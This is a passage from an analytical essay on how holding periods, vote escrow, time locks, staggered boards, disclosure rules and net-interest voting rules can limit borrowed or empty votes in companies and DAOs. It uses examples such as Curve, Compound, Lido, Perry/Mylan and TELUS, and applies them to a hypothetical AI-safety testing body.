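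Here *t* is the number of tokens in each snapshot and *w* is the weight given to that snapshot. The weights add up to one. Suppose the invented company with 100 million shares based votes on average daily holdings over a year. Borrowing 6 million shares for five days would yield about 82,000 votes. To get 6 million votes from a five-day loan, the borrower would need 438 million shares, more than four times as many as exist.

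Wango and colleagues suggest giving older snapshots more weight when an organisation fears an attack, and newer ones more when it wants to encourage trading. Favouring old snapshots brings back the first half of the record-date dilemma, because people who have sold keep much of their influence. A stricter rule would count only a person's smallest balance during the period, which would give no votes to recent borrowers or recent sellers.

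France gives long-term shareholders extra votes instead of excluding newcomers. Under the Florange law of 2014, a share in a listed French company carries two votes once the same person has held it in registered form for two years, unless shareholders opt out by a two-thirds majority. The second vote normally disappears when the owner transfers the share, so a borrower gets only one vote per share.

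This is a mild defence. If every other voter in the invented company had double votes, the opponents' lead would grow from 6 million votes to 12 million. The borrower would need twice as many shares, and the fee for borrowing them for five days would rise from about $20,500 to $41,000.

Shares bought for the short term helped preserve double votes for long-term shareholders at the carmaker Renault. In April 2015, the French government raised its stake from 15 per cent to almost 20 per cent before shareholders voted on whether to opt out of double votes. It called the increase temporary and bought options as partial protection against a fall in the share price. The opt-out won a majority but not the required two-thirds, so the government kept its double votes.

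### A year instead of five days

A strict holding period raises the cost of borrowing much more than double votes do. The table uses the earlier invented example of 6 million shares worth $300 million, with the same lending rate and collateral terms.

| Time the borrower must hold the shares | Lending fee | Cost of raising collateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | $20,500 | $84,000 | $104,000 |
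| 180 days | $740,000 | $3.0 million | $3.8 million |
| One year | $1.5 million | $6.1 million | $7.6 million |
| Two years | $3.0 million | $12.2 million | $15.2 million |

With a one-year holding period and the same $500,000 allowance for legal risk, an attempt with a 50% chance of success pays only if the borrower stands to gain more than about $16 million, compared with $1.2 million with no holding period. Perry's expected $28 million from the Mylan merger would still have been above that threshold.

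But a borrower that has to start a year ahead knows even less about the ballot and the other voters, so it is unlikely to have a 50 per cent chance. If its chance is the 2.3 per cent assumed earlier for a vote picked at random, it needs to gain more than $350 million.

The lender may also end the loan early. If a lender has a 5 per cent chance of recalling its shares in any month, the borrower has a 54 per cent chance of keeping them for a year. The borrower could replace recalled shares with shares from another lender, so an institution would have to decide whether the new shares continue the old holding period or start a new one. Once an American investor had disclosed a 6 per cent stake, other shareholders would also have months to ask why the investor held it.

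### Who may put a question on the ballot

American law already uses holding periods to decide which shareholders may put a proposal to a vote, but not who may vote on it. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a company must include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in the voting papers it sends out. To qualify, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year, and must intend to keep the shares until the meeting.

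A hedge fund can easily afford these amounts, so the main barrier is the waiting time. A fund that first bought Anthropic shares when the company listed in November 2026 could not use the one-year tier until November 2027.

The rule may not last that long. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish it and leave the matter to state law and each company's own rules (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). The SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority. McRitchie, who opposes the change, reports in *Lobby Day* (2026) that public comments closed on 20 November and that a final vote could come before the 2027 season of shareholder meetings. He also points out that boards can often change a company's bylaws without asking shareholders.

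SEC staff have already withdrawn from most disputes over which shareholder proposals companies may exclude. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, companies excluded fewer proposals in 2026 and shareholders brought many more lawsuits. Abolishing Rule 14a-8 would let companies set their own holding periods for proposals where state law allowed it, though it would not make votes easier to borrow. A board that disliked questions about AI safety could set a very long holding period.

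### Locking up votes

A voter who has met a holding period can still sell the next day. Vote escrow deals with this by keeping the voter invested after the decision. Curve, a blockchain exchange mainly for tokens meant to keep a stable price, introduced the best-known version in 2020. Holders of its CRV token lock their tokens for between one week and four years. Curve's *What is veCRV?* gives the formula:

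voting weight = tokens × years left on the lock / 4

A woman who locks 1,000 tokens for four years starts with 1,000 votes. After a year she has 750, and when the lock ends she has none and can withdraw her tokens. A one-year lock would have given her 250 votes at the start. Someone who locked tokens for a week would need 208,000 of them to start with 1,000 votes.

Vote escrow makes flash loans useless, because the borrower can't repay the locked tokens within the same transaction. An ordinary lender would have to wait until the lock expired to get the tokens back. According to Curve's *How to participate in governance?*, Curve also counts only the voting weight people had when a proposal was created, so tokens locked afterward add no weight in that vote.

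Pahari and colleagues found that none of the 15 DAOs in their sample that require locking had suffered an attack by someone acquiring tokens for a vote. By contrast, they describe a user of Aave, a large lending system, who bought many tokens and held them only while two proposals were open. But 15 is a small number, and the researchers chose only large DAOs that were still active, so the sample would have excluded any that an attack had destroyed.

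*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* uses a formal model to explain why locks might help. A large holder, or "whale", weighs its private gain from a harmful proposal against the cost of buying enough votes and the loss on its own tokens. The danger is greatest when the whale has a medium-sized stake, big enough to win cheaply but too small for it to bear much of the damage. A lock makes it harder for the whale to sell before the damage lowers the token price, without making trading more expensive for everyone else.

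The same study tested the model on 570 DAOs. Deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs that used locking or similar schemes. This supports the model only indirectly. Many of these schemes also pay people to lock tokens, which could attract deposits without improving decisions.

### How Convex undid the four-year lock

Convex Finance offers an alternative to Curve users who don't want to lock up their money for four years. They deposit CRV, which Convex locks permanently, and receive one cvxCRV token for each CRV (Convex Finance, *Understanding cvxCRV*). They can earn income on the cvxCRV or sell it at any time. Convex doesn't convert it back, so anyone who wants CRV again has to find a buyer for their cvxCRV, often at a large discount.

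Convex keeps the votes, and it had 53 per cent of Curve's voting power when Pahari and colleagues measured it. Holders of another token, CVX, decide how Convex uses those votes, and Convex Finance's *Understanding CVX* says they must lock their tokens for at least 16 weeks. A 16-week lock can therefore give influence over Curve that used to require a four-year commitment.

Some buyers don't lock any tokens themselves and instead pay people with locked tokens to vote a particular way. *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan, 2023) studied Votium, a market for these payments. Most of the payments are for regular votes on which of Curve's trading pools should receive newly created CRV. By March 2023 Votium had handled $248 million in payments. After an early phase, a pool's share of the payments and its share of the votes moved almost exactly together, with a correlation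 of 0.99. That doesn't prove that the payments caused the votes, since some voters had money in the pools they supported.

The biggest buyer was Frax, which issues a token meant to stay at one dollar. It had locked only about 0.1 per cent of the CRV in escrow, but it spent $104 million through Votium. Lloyd and colleagues estimate that this bought 6.7 billion votes, at 1.5 cents each. Frax's votes through Convex cost 2.2 cents each, and those from locking CRV directly cost 5.1 cents (or 3.6 cents on the totals given in the same study). These prices make renting look cheaper than it is, because Frax will get back its locked tokens but not the money it paid to voters. Still, a buyer who doesn't want to keep the tokens can avoid the lock by renting votes.

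Curve could have made this harder by refusing to let Convex lock CRV. Contracts need approval to lock CRV, and Convex was one of nine that had it. A company with escrowed shares would face the same choice. If it let a holding company lock shares, investors could trade shares in the holding company while the locked shares and their votes stayed where they were.

### Voters who stay away

European companies had a milder kind of escrow long before blockchains existed. In many countries, shareholders who wanted to vote had to deposit or block their shares for several days before a meeting. This helped companies confirm who owned bearer shares, which have no central list of owners. It also prevented shareholders from selling before the meeting and still voting.

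Many investment funds didn't vote because they wanted to stay free to sell. The problem was worst for foreign funds, whose shares passed through several banks that each needed time to block and release them. In 2007 the EU adopted a directive on shareholder rights that banned share blocking, mainly to make voting across borders easier. Companies with bearer shares now use a record date no more than 30 days before the meeting, and shareholders can sell freely after it.

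Share blocking would have been a poor defence against borrowed votes anyway, since a loan of a week or so could cover the blocked days. It might even have helped the borrower by discouraging other shareholders from voting. If a third of the voters on each side of the invented case didn't vote because of blocking, the opponents' lead would shrink from 6 million votes to 4 million, and the borrower's five-day fee would fall from about $20,500 to $13,700.

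DAOs with long locks have a similar problem. Pendle, a blockchain trading system, announced in January 2026 that it would replace locks of up to two years with a 14-day wait for withdrawals. Only 20 per cent of its tokens were in escrow, and it thought its weekly votes were too complicated for many users. Jaupi's *Pendle Sparks Debate With veTokenomics Phase-Out Plan* reports that Curve's founder, Michael Egorov, called the decision a mistake, while the head of another lending business said long locks "often concentrate influence".

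At Curve, people who lock tokens don't necessarily take part in running the organisation. Lloyd and colleagues counted 9,551 accounts with locked CRV, of which 2,555 had voted on where new tokens should go, a decision that could earn them money. Proposals to add new pools drew an average of only 24 voters. An oversight body that copied Curve's escrow but had no money to hand out might find that hardly anyone locked tokens.

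### Patience, hedges and rented accounts

An AI agent can keep accounts open and renew memberships for years with almost no supervision. But someone still has to pay for the shares or the collateral, and tying up $300 million for a year costs an agent's owner as much as it costs anyone else. So a holding period is still a serious obstacle at a large company.

A holding period is a much smaller obstacle at a body where votes are cheap. At an assumed fee of $1,000 a year, ten memberships, enough to outvote the original Swedish group on Microsoft's file format, would cost $30,000 over three years. The fire association's 180-day rule would not stop a company that planned a year ahead and enrolled 230 people. Waiting also costs little in neglected DAOs. A one-year wait would hardly have deterred BarnBridge's attacker, whose votes cost $600.

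An investor who owns shares but hedges the risk can satisfy a holding period or vote escrow, since escrow normally stops the owner from selling but not from hedging. The investor might buy 6 million shares, pass their risk to a bank through a swap, and hold or lock them for as long as the rules require. If the arrangement costs two percentage points a year, it comes to about $6 million, less than the $7.6 million cost of borrowing the shares for a year. There is also no lender who can recall the shares.

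Holding periods can even exclude investors who bear the risk of their shares. Perry bore the risk of its Rubicon shares while two banks owned them, yet a one-year holding period would have stopped it from voting those shares at the meeting for which it bought them back. The same rule would have let an investor vote after owning shares for a year, even if it had hedged all of them.

Renting votes also avoids both defences, because the shares or tokens never move. LobbyFi's customers use votes from people who may have owned their tokens for years. Somebody could also sell an old account, or a small company that has long been a member, and the buyer would inherit its history. An institution could restart the holding period whenever control of a member changes, but only if it can find out who controls each member. AI delegates create the same problem in a way that is legal and much more common.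 If a thousand long-term shareholders let one AI system vote for them, every share meets the required holding period, however long it is.

### When long-standing members have too much power

Rules that favour long ownership also protect people who already have power. Wango and colleagues warn that established holders can keep a lot of influence after their interests have diverged from the organisation's. In a new organisation, nobody has held tokens for long, so these rules offer little protection when it may be most needed.

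A waiting period may keep out people an AI oversight committee needs. If a new kind of model creates a danger a standards committee has never considered, the researchers who understand it may not be members yet. A 180-day wait would exclude them from an urgent vote and leave the decision to companies that joined years ago. The committee could let newcomers speak and propose changes immediately but make them wait to vote. It would then have the benefit of their expertise, though older members could still reject their proposals.

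Existing voters may also be able to abolish the lock. In April 2025 the leaders of PancakeSwap, another blockchain exchange, proposed ending its escrow system, arguing that it had become inefficient and hard to follow. Rekt's *Sweet Betrayal* reported that some accounts had locked large amounts of the exchange's token just before the proposal appeared, which might give them just under half the votes. Egorov, whose own exchange depends on escrow, called the plan a "governance attack at its finest", according to Blockworks' *PancakeSwap veCAKE gets sliced in new proposal*. He warned that insiders could use their locked tokens to win the vote and then release them early.

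The proposal passed. PancakeSwap could have prevented this kind of early exit with a rule that any change to the escrow applied only to new locks. Anyone who locked tokens to abolish the system would then have had to leave them locked until the original unlock date.

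## Can time locks limit the damage of a captured vote?

A time lock is a compulsory delay between a decision and its taking effect. The decision is in public view during the delay, so other people have a chance to notice a problem and stop it. Time locks don't prevent a borrower from winning the vote, which is what holding periods and vote escrow try to do.

### How long the delay must be

The delay has to be longer than the defenders need to respond:

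delay > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Somebody must also be able to cancel the decision during the delay, or people can only watch it take effect. OpenZeppelin (2023) found this fault in software that relays decisions from Compound, the lending DAO, to other blockchains. Anyone could see a malicious action waiting to take effect, but nobody could cancel it until a new proposal had passed to change who was in charge. Compound acknowledged the problem but did not fix it.

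Suppose Lantern, the invented testing company, delays every shareholder decision by 14 days, and a trading firm has just used borrowed votes to abolish the safety test. The table compares a rule that lets a small committee cancel the decision with one that requires shareholders to vote again.

| Step | Committee can cancel | Shareholders must vote again |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice who cast the deciding votes | 4 days | 4 days |
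| Directors or committee members investigate and decide to act | 5 days | 5 days |
| They cancel the decision | 1 day | 30 days, to call and hold a meeting |
| Total | 10 days | 39 days |

The committee finishes with four days to spare. If shareholders have to vote again, the test disappears 25 days before they meet.

Even four spare days may be too few. If the vote falls just before a holiday and staff take nine days to notice, the committee needs 15 days and misses the deadline. Detection could also be slow because every borrowed ballot is valid. An institution should therefore make the delay long enough for a slow response, not just an average one. AI agents that monitor votes could cut detection time to minutes, but people would still need time to investigate and agree.

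Software can enforce the delay on a blockchain, but at an ordinary company the delay is only a rule, which a director would break by dropping the test on the second day. A court could order Lantern to restore the test, but the order might come too late to matter.

### Which decisions should wait longest

Routine business would be too slow if every decision had to wait as long as the most dangerous ones. An oversight body can set longer delays for decisions that are harder to undo. The delays below are only examples. A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

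| Decision | How to undo it | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, such as the price of a test | Vote again | 14 days |
| Replacing directors | Elect others, though the new directors can act in the meantime | 30 days |
| Releasing model weights or destroying records | Impossible | 60 days, plus the consent of a second body |
| Changing the voting rules | Vote again, but under the new rules | 90 days |

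A rule change waits longer than the destruction of records because it could otherwise be used to shorten the wait for destroying them. Suppose the destruction of records had to wait 60 days and a rule change only 10. Someone with borrowed votes could pass two decisions at the same meeting, one to destroy the records and one to abolish the 60-day delay for all decisions, including those already waiting. The records would be gone after 10 days. A rule change must therefore wait at least as long as the slowest decision it could speed up.

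A change to the voting rules is also worth more to a borrower than a single policy, because lowering the quorum or removing a holding period makes later votes cheaper to win. These changes may sound technical, so other voters may take longer to see why they matter.

### Compound's two days

In July 2024 a pseudonymous trader called Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound's DAO for 499,000 COMP governance tokens, worth about $24 million, to put into an investment scheme that the group ran. The proposal passed on Sunday 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Only 57 blockchain addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

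The group had already failed twice. Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the record of an attempt earlier that month, shows about 119,000 votes in favour and 579,000 against. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues suspect that the group was testing how many votes its opponents could gather. Between that attempt and the final vote, the opponents gained about 55,000 votes and the supporters gained more than 560,000.

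Compound's security adviser had already traced 325,000 tokens from the same exchange to new addresses and warned the community, but acting in time was difficult. Under Compound's rules, a proposal went through about two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day time lock. During the time lock, only the proposer could cancel it, unless the proposer's voting power fell below 25,000 votes, in which case anyone could.

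Within about an hour of the result, an opponent submitted a counter-proposal to give a community group control of the time lock. CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether this could stop the transfer. Under Compound's timetable, the counter-proposal could not, because any new decision took about a week and the tokens could move in two days.

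The counter-proposal could still have limited the damage. Compound would record who could vote on it a few hours before the 499,000 tokens could move, so the Golden Boys could not use those tokens to defeat it. alextnetto.eth and colleagues estimated that the transfer would raise the group's share of all COMP votes from 6 per cent to 11 per cent, or about 1.1 million votes. Few Compound proposals drew that many votes. The transfer looked like an investment, but it would therefore have had much the same effect as changing the voting rules.

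The two sides then struck a bargain. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reported that Compound's supporters proposed paying 30 per cent of its reserves each year to people who locked up COMP, and that the transfer was called off before it could take effect. OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* counts this as a prevented attack. Humpy denied trying to steal anything. As a large COMP holder, he would benefit from the new payments.

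Without the time lock, the tokens could have moved as soon as voting closed. But the delay worked only because Humpy was willing to settle. The group had bought its tokens on the open market, so it lost money when COMP's price fell by about 7 per cent after the vote. A borrower with no stake would have had less reason to compromise, and an AI developer that wanted to abolish a safety test might not settle for money.

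### Letting objectors extend the delay

Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, lengthens the delay before a vote takes effect when more people object. Customers deposit ether, which earns rewards for helping to run Ethereum, and receive a token called stETH as a receipt. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on how Lido works. Someone who captured an LDO vote could endanger the deposits of people who had no say in it.

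LDO holders approved a remedy called dual governance in May 2025. Under Lido's *LIP-28*, decisions normally wait three days. People who object can lock up their stETH, and once they have locked 1 per cent of the supply, the delay starts to grow:

delay in days = 5 + 40 × (percentage locked − 1) / 9

If objectors lock 5.5 per cent, the delay is 25 days. At 10 per cent it reaches the maximum of 45 days. If they still have more than 10 per cent locked when the 45 days end, Lido cannot carry out any decision the system covers until they have withdrawn their ether.

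*Dual Governance mechanism design* (sam, pshe and colleagues, 2024) explains that the mechanism is meant to let a small, attentive group delay a decision until everyone else has had time to examine it and act. LDO holders can use the same time to cancel the decision.

Somebody could borrow stETH to delay a decision, but not to pass one. Lido can carry out waiting decisions during a short period between rounds of objection, so someone with 1 per cent of stETH cannot block everything forever. Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software mathematically, proved a limit on how long objectors can hold up a decision without leaving. Those who do leave must wait another 60 to 180 days for their ether, according to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*. This wait discourages people from leaving over minor disputes.

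An AI oversight body could copy Lido's growing delay, but it couldn't offer people the same way out. Lido's customers can protect themselves by withdrawing their money. People at risk from a dangerous AI model have nothing to withdraw, so a delay helps them only if somebody eventually cancels the decision.

### Boards that change slowly

Companies can put the delay between elections instead of after a vote. On a staggered board, shareholders usually elect a third of the directors each year for three-year terms. An outsider who wants a majority has to win two elections at least a year apart.

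*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) studied hostile bids, in which a buyer tries to acquire a company against its directors' wishes. Between 1996 and 2000, no hostile bidder won an election against an "effective" staggered board, meaning one the bidder could not get around. Such boards raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 per cent. But Bebchuk and colleagues also estimated that these boards cut the returns of targets' shareholders by 8 to 10 per cent, because some shareholders missed out on a good offer. They proposed that courts stop managers from blocking a bid after losing one election.

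Gordon asked in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?* why anyone should be shocked that these defences work. Bainbridge agreed in *Director primacy in corporate takeovers* that companies mainly adopted staggered boards to resist takeovers, but defended the directors' authority to decide. The dispute is over whether a company's independence is worth more than the bidder's offer. An AI oversight body would use a staggered board largely to keep outsiders from taking over quickly, so the evidence that staggered boards work matters more than the lost takeover profits. However, the study concerned bidders who wanted to own the company, not people who borrowed votes.

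Having to win a second election doesn't cost a borrower much, and most of the protection comes from the warning it gives other shareholders. In the earlier invented case, each attempt cost about $604,000, including the legal risk. With an even chance of winning each election, the borrower would win both a quarter of the time, and the gain needed to justify trying would rise from $1.2 million to about $3.6 million. If a year's warning helped other shareholders cut the borrower's chance in the second election to 10 per cent, the gain needed would be about $18 million.

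Anthropic plans to stagger its board once the founders' special shares disappear, although KSL notes that large American companies have mostly moved towards electing every director annually this century. If the three seats outside the Long-Term Benefit Trust's control fell into different groups, a borrower would need three elections over at least two years to win them all. But a director elected with borrowed votes would also serve for three years instead of one, so each captured seat would be more valuable and mistakes would take longer to correct.

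### Emergencies and the power to cancel

Delays can be dangerous when an oversight body needs to act quickly. If Lantern discovered that its test missed a serious risk and voted to replace the test, a 14-day delay would let developers release models under the faulty test for two more weeks. Lantern could delay only the decisions that loosen its oversight and let stricter ones take effect immediately. A developer might then borrow votes to impose a ruinous test on a rival, so the stricter rules should expire after a few weeks unless a second vote confirms them.

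Many institutions let a few people bypass the delay in an emergency. If they can use the bypass for anything, it becomes the easiest target, as Beanstalk's emergency rule did. A power that can only pause activity is safer. For example, Compound's "pause guardian" can stop new loans but cannot stop customers from withdrawing money or repaying what they owe. At Lido, three members of a six-person committee could pause withdrawals for 11 days, but only once and only before a set expiry date, according to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*.

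Longer delays complicated Lido's emergency arrangements. An 11-day pause might end before LDO holders could make a repair that objectors had delayed for 45 days. A longer pause could create a deadlock, because objectors could not leave while withdrawals were paused, and Lido could not make the repair until they had left. Lido therefore created one committee to extend a pause and another to break a deadlock.

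A third committee can switch dual governance off entirely if five of its seven members agree. Three of the original seven worked on Lido, so they would need only two outsiders. Lido intended this power to end in June 2026, but its *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping it until June 2027, partly because AI tools were helping people find faults in blockchain software faster.

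The power to cancel decisions is also worth capturing because, as Feichtinger and colleagues warn, whoever holds it can block anything they dislike. An AI developer that controlled Lantern's cancelling committee could stop every stricter test without borrowing any votes.

After the dispute with Humpy, Compound gave a group of signers the power to cancel malicious proposals until a set date. The power lapsed on 17 February 2025, and Compound did not propose renewing it until late March. It lapsed again that September, as Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) records. In February 2026, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended it to 2030. The longer term makes another lapse less likely, but it gives the group a veto for four years.

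*Formalizing the Community Multisig* (cylon, PGov and RexShinka, 2025) proposed paying each of the eight signers $1,500 a month. A briber could offer a signer ten years' pay for $180,000, which is small compared with the $24 million at stake in Humpy's proposal.

An institution could give its committee the weaker power to suspend a decision and order one more vote with a new record date. A genuine majority could still win that vote, but a borrower who had already returned the shares would have to borrow them again under closer scrutiny.

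## Can votes be tied to the interests they are meant to serve?

Holding periods and time locks treat all voters alike, whatever they hope to gain. An interest-alignment rule instead allows only holders with a suitable economic interest to vote, or bars holders with a conflicting one. Such a rule makes sense only if votes without a matching stake tend to produce worse decisions, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

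### When empty voting helps

Hu and Black worry most about voters who gain when the company loses. Brav and Mathews (2011), in *Empty voting and the efficiency of corporate governance*, modelled such a voter and found that it can still improve a company's decisions overall. In their model, a trader such as a hedge fund has better information than the other shareholders and can hold more votes than shares. It sometimes ends up betting against the company and voting to lower its value, but at other times it owns shares and votes to raise their value.

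Whether the company gains on balance depends partly on how well the other shareholders would have voted. Suppose a trader who controls the result picks the better option 75 per cent of the time. That is an improvement if the others would have been right 60 per cent of the time, but not if they would have been right 90 per cent.

Brav and Mathews find that empty voting tends to do harm when separating votes from shares is cheap and other shareholders are likely to vote the right way. Separation does look cheap, since Christoffersen and colleagues found that the average vote costs nothing to borrow.

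Ribstein (2010), in *The obscure efficiency of empty voting*, used the model to defend Perry's position at Mylan. He argued that a typical investor owns shares in both the buyer and the target and so cares about their combined value, and that a well-informed fund on both sides of the deal might do the same. But Perry had hedged, so it could have gained even from a merger that reduced the companies' combined value, while an investor who owned both without a hedge could have lost.

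Brav and Mathews's trader wants to make money from the company's shares. *The Economics of Decoupling* (Speit and Voss, 2020) studies an activist who instead wants to block a reform. In the model, everyone knows that the reform would raise the company's value by Δ and that the activist gains *b* if it fails. She needs a fraction *k* of the votes to block it.

If the activist buys the shares first and then looks for a hedge, the seller of the hedge knows what she plans and charges her for the full loss. Blocking the reform then pays only if her gain, *b*, is greater than *k* × Δ, the fraction of votes she needs times the value of the reform. For a reform worth $100 million that needs a two-thirds majority, she must control a third of the votes and bear a loss of about $33 million, so she would give up if she stood to gain only $10 million. If she borrows the votes instead, she bears no loss,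 and lenders charge her nothing because none of them expects its own votes to matter, so she blocks the reform however little she gains.

A third method is to buy the hedge before the shares. The result then depends on what shareholders expect. If they think the reform will fail, they sell cheaply and she can block it even for a small gain.

Speit and Voss conclude that share loans and similar trades in votes do the most harm. Their result for buying first depends on the hedge seller knowing the activist's motives, so a secretive buyer could be more dangerous than the one in their model. An AI developer that borrowed Lantern's shares to get rid of a test would be much more like this activist than like Brav and Mathews's trader.

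### Making borrowed votes visible

The mildest rules leave every vote in place and require people to disclose what they hold. Since 2024, an American investor that passes 5 per cent of a company's shares and may seek influence has had five business days to report it, instead of ten calendar days. Someone who borrows 4.9 per cent doesn't have to report under this rule. Large investment managers also list their shareholdings every quarter, but Hu and Black noted that these lists omit the swaps and other contracts that cancel the risk of owning the shares.

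The fund reports on shares left on loan come too late to affect a vote. Funds file them by the end of August for the year to the end of June, so a loan made in early July may not become public for almost fourteen months. The reports also don't name the borrower.

The SEC's Rule 10c-1a, adopted in October 2023, would make information about share lending available sooner. It requires firms to report share loans to FINRA, which would publish data on them but keep the names of lenders and borrowers confidential. A company could see borrowing jump before its record date, but would still have to work out who the borrowers were.

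The rule has not taken effect. On 25 August 2025 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had failed to consider the combined economic impact of this rule and a related short-selling rule, according to Free Writings' *Fifth Circuit Remands SEC Securities Lending and Short Sale Rules* (2025). The court sent both rules back to the SEC without cancelling them. That December the SEC postponed the start of reporting to 28 September 2028 and publication to 29 March 2029, as Free Writings reported.

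In *SEC Further Delays Securities Lending and Short Position Reporting Compliance* (2025), Orrick took the long delay as a sign that the rules might not survive. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Delays Compliance for Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules*, SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw criticised the order because she thought firms would read it as a message not to bother preparing, since "the Rules will be changing".

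Even prompt disclosure has limits. The fund or funds in the Henderson Investment case could have revealed everything after the vote and still kept the profit.

### Suspending votes that nobody declared

France penalises failure to disclose borrowed votes. Anyone who temporarily holds more than 0.5 per cent of a listed company's votes, through a share loan or a similar contract, must tell the company and the market regulator by the second business day before a shareholder meeting. The holder must declare the number of shares, who provided them, when the contract ends and any agreement about how to vote. The company then publishes this information.

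A borrower who does not disclose the borrowed shares loses the votes on them at that meeting and any later one until returning them. A court can cancel a decision that the borrower helped to pass and suspend the borrower's voting rights for up to five years.

This threshold is low enough to cover both Laxey's loan at British Land and the trading firm's loan at Lantern. But a borrower who declares the loan on time can still vote every share. Other shareholders get a couple of days' warning, and some who had not planned to vote may decide to. The French rule also does not cover investors who buy and hedge, as Perry did, because they have no duty to return the shares.

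An AI oversight body could refuse to count borrowed votes even when the borrower declares them, but it would still have to find the loans that borrowers hide.

### Counting votes by net interest

By 2008 Hu and Black had collected more than 80 examples of votes being separated from ownership, up from 21 two years earlier. Managers also used the tactic. During a takeover battle, one Hungarian company bought back 40 per cent of its own shares and lent them to friendly banks, which could then vote the shares without bearing the risk of owning them.

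Hu and Black (2008), in *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II*, therefore went beyond their earlier call for disclosure and proposed that the law bar anyone with a negative economic interest in a company from voting. Companies could also adopt a stricter rule, requiring holders of more than, say, 1 per cent of the shares to declare that their votes exceeded their economic ownership by no more than a set margin, such as 20 per cent.

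The table applies both rules to a company with 100 million shares. Economic ownership is the number of shares in the "Owned" column minus the number hedged. All figures are in millions of shares or votes.

| Owned | Borrowed | Hedged | Votes held | Economic ownership | Votes counted under the legal bar alone | Votes counted with the 20% rule as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
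| 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row describes a voter with nothing at stake. Hu and Black would not have the law bar such a voter, who has no incentive to vote well or badly. Perry's net stake in Mylan was zero, and the proposal ignores outside holdings such as its King shares, so the legal bar alone would have let Perry vote all its Mylan shares. The 20 per cent rule would have prevented that. It would also have cut Laxey's votes at British Land from about 9 per cent to 1.2 per cent, weakening a campaign that Hu and Black thought might be useful.

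Economic ownership can be hard to measure. If a woman owns a million shares and buys the right to sell them at $45, she bears almost all of a small price change when the shares trade far above $45 and almost none when they trade far below. In 2006 Hu and Black tried to write a general formula for such positions but gave up because it became "absurdly complex". Their later proposal has shareholders calculate and declare their own economic ownership, and a court could order a new vote if a declaration turned out to be false.

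The declaration describes the holder's position on the record date, so someone could own shares outright that day and hedge them the next morning. Hu and Black propose shortening the gap between the record date and the meeting to a few days, and note that Britain had already cut it to two business days.

Hu and Black also worried that managers would write rules to silence their critics. Under their proposal, an existing company would need approval from a majority of its unaffiliated shareholders to adopt a rule, and the rule could not exempt anyone or depend on how long people had held their shares. They considered holding periods a familiar way to favour insiders.

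Under another of their proposals, a bank that holds shares to cover a swap would have to pass the votes to the client who bears the risk. That would have settled the dispute over Sears Canada, where Scotiabank kept the votes that its client wanted. The Ontario Securities Commission stopped Scotiabank from voting, but only because it found that Sears Holdings had offered the bank a side benefit.

### Leaving out conflicted holders

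An AI developer that bought 60,000 Lantern shares and never hedged them would pass any test of net interest, yet it might accept a loss on the shares to escape a safety test. To stop it from voting, Lantern would have to consider what the developer gains elsewhere.

When a company's controlling shareholder wants to buy out the others or do business with the company, many countries require approval from a majority of the shareholders with no conflict of interest. Lantern could similarly exclude the votes of any developer whose models it tests.

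But excluding some holders gives the remaining votes more weight. If developers owned 400,000 of Lantern's million shares and could not vote, 60,000 borrowed shares would make up 10 per cent of the eligible votes instead of 6 per cent. The Henderson Investment buyout failed under such a rule. An exclusion rule therefore also has to cover borrowers.

### Why a Canadian court declined to act

A dispute at TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a voter's interest matches its votes. TELUS had voting and non-voting shares because Canadian law limited foreign ownership. By 2012 it no longer needed both, and its board proposed converting each non-voting share into a voting share. The voting shares had traded at a slightly higher price, and the gap narrowed after the announcement.

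Mason Capital, a New York hedge fund, bet that the price gap between TELUS's voting and non-voting shares would widen again. It acquired about 33 million voting shares, or 19 per cent of the class, and paid for them largely by selling non-voting shares short, according to Mondaq's *A Call to Arms on Empty Voting*. Mason would profit if the gap widened, even if TELUS as a whole lost value.

*Empty Voting* (Tingle, 2012), a post on a Canadian law blog, gives two estimates of Mason's economic interest in TELUS. The company put it at 0.21 per cent. Bernard Black, of Hu and Black, who had financial ties to Mason, put it at 5.5 per cent, or 18 million shares. Under the 20 per cent rule that Black had helped propose, Mason could have cast about 800,000 votes on the first estimate and 21.6 million on the second.

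When Mason tried to call its own shareholder meeting, the trial judge blocked it on technical grounds. The judge added that when a voter has no economic interest in the company, "the premise underlying the shareholder vote is subverted", according to a TELUS news release quoted in BIV's *Court backs Telus in battle with hedge fund*. The judge also thought a court might deny an empty voter the right to call a meeting, according to Davies' *Guide to Shareholder Activism and Proxy Contests in Canada*.

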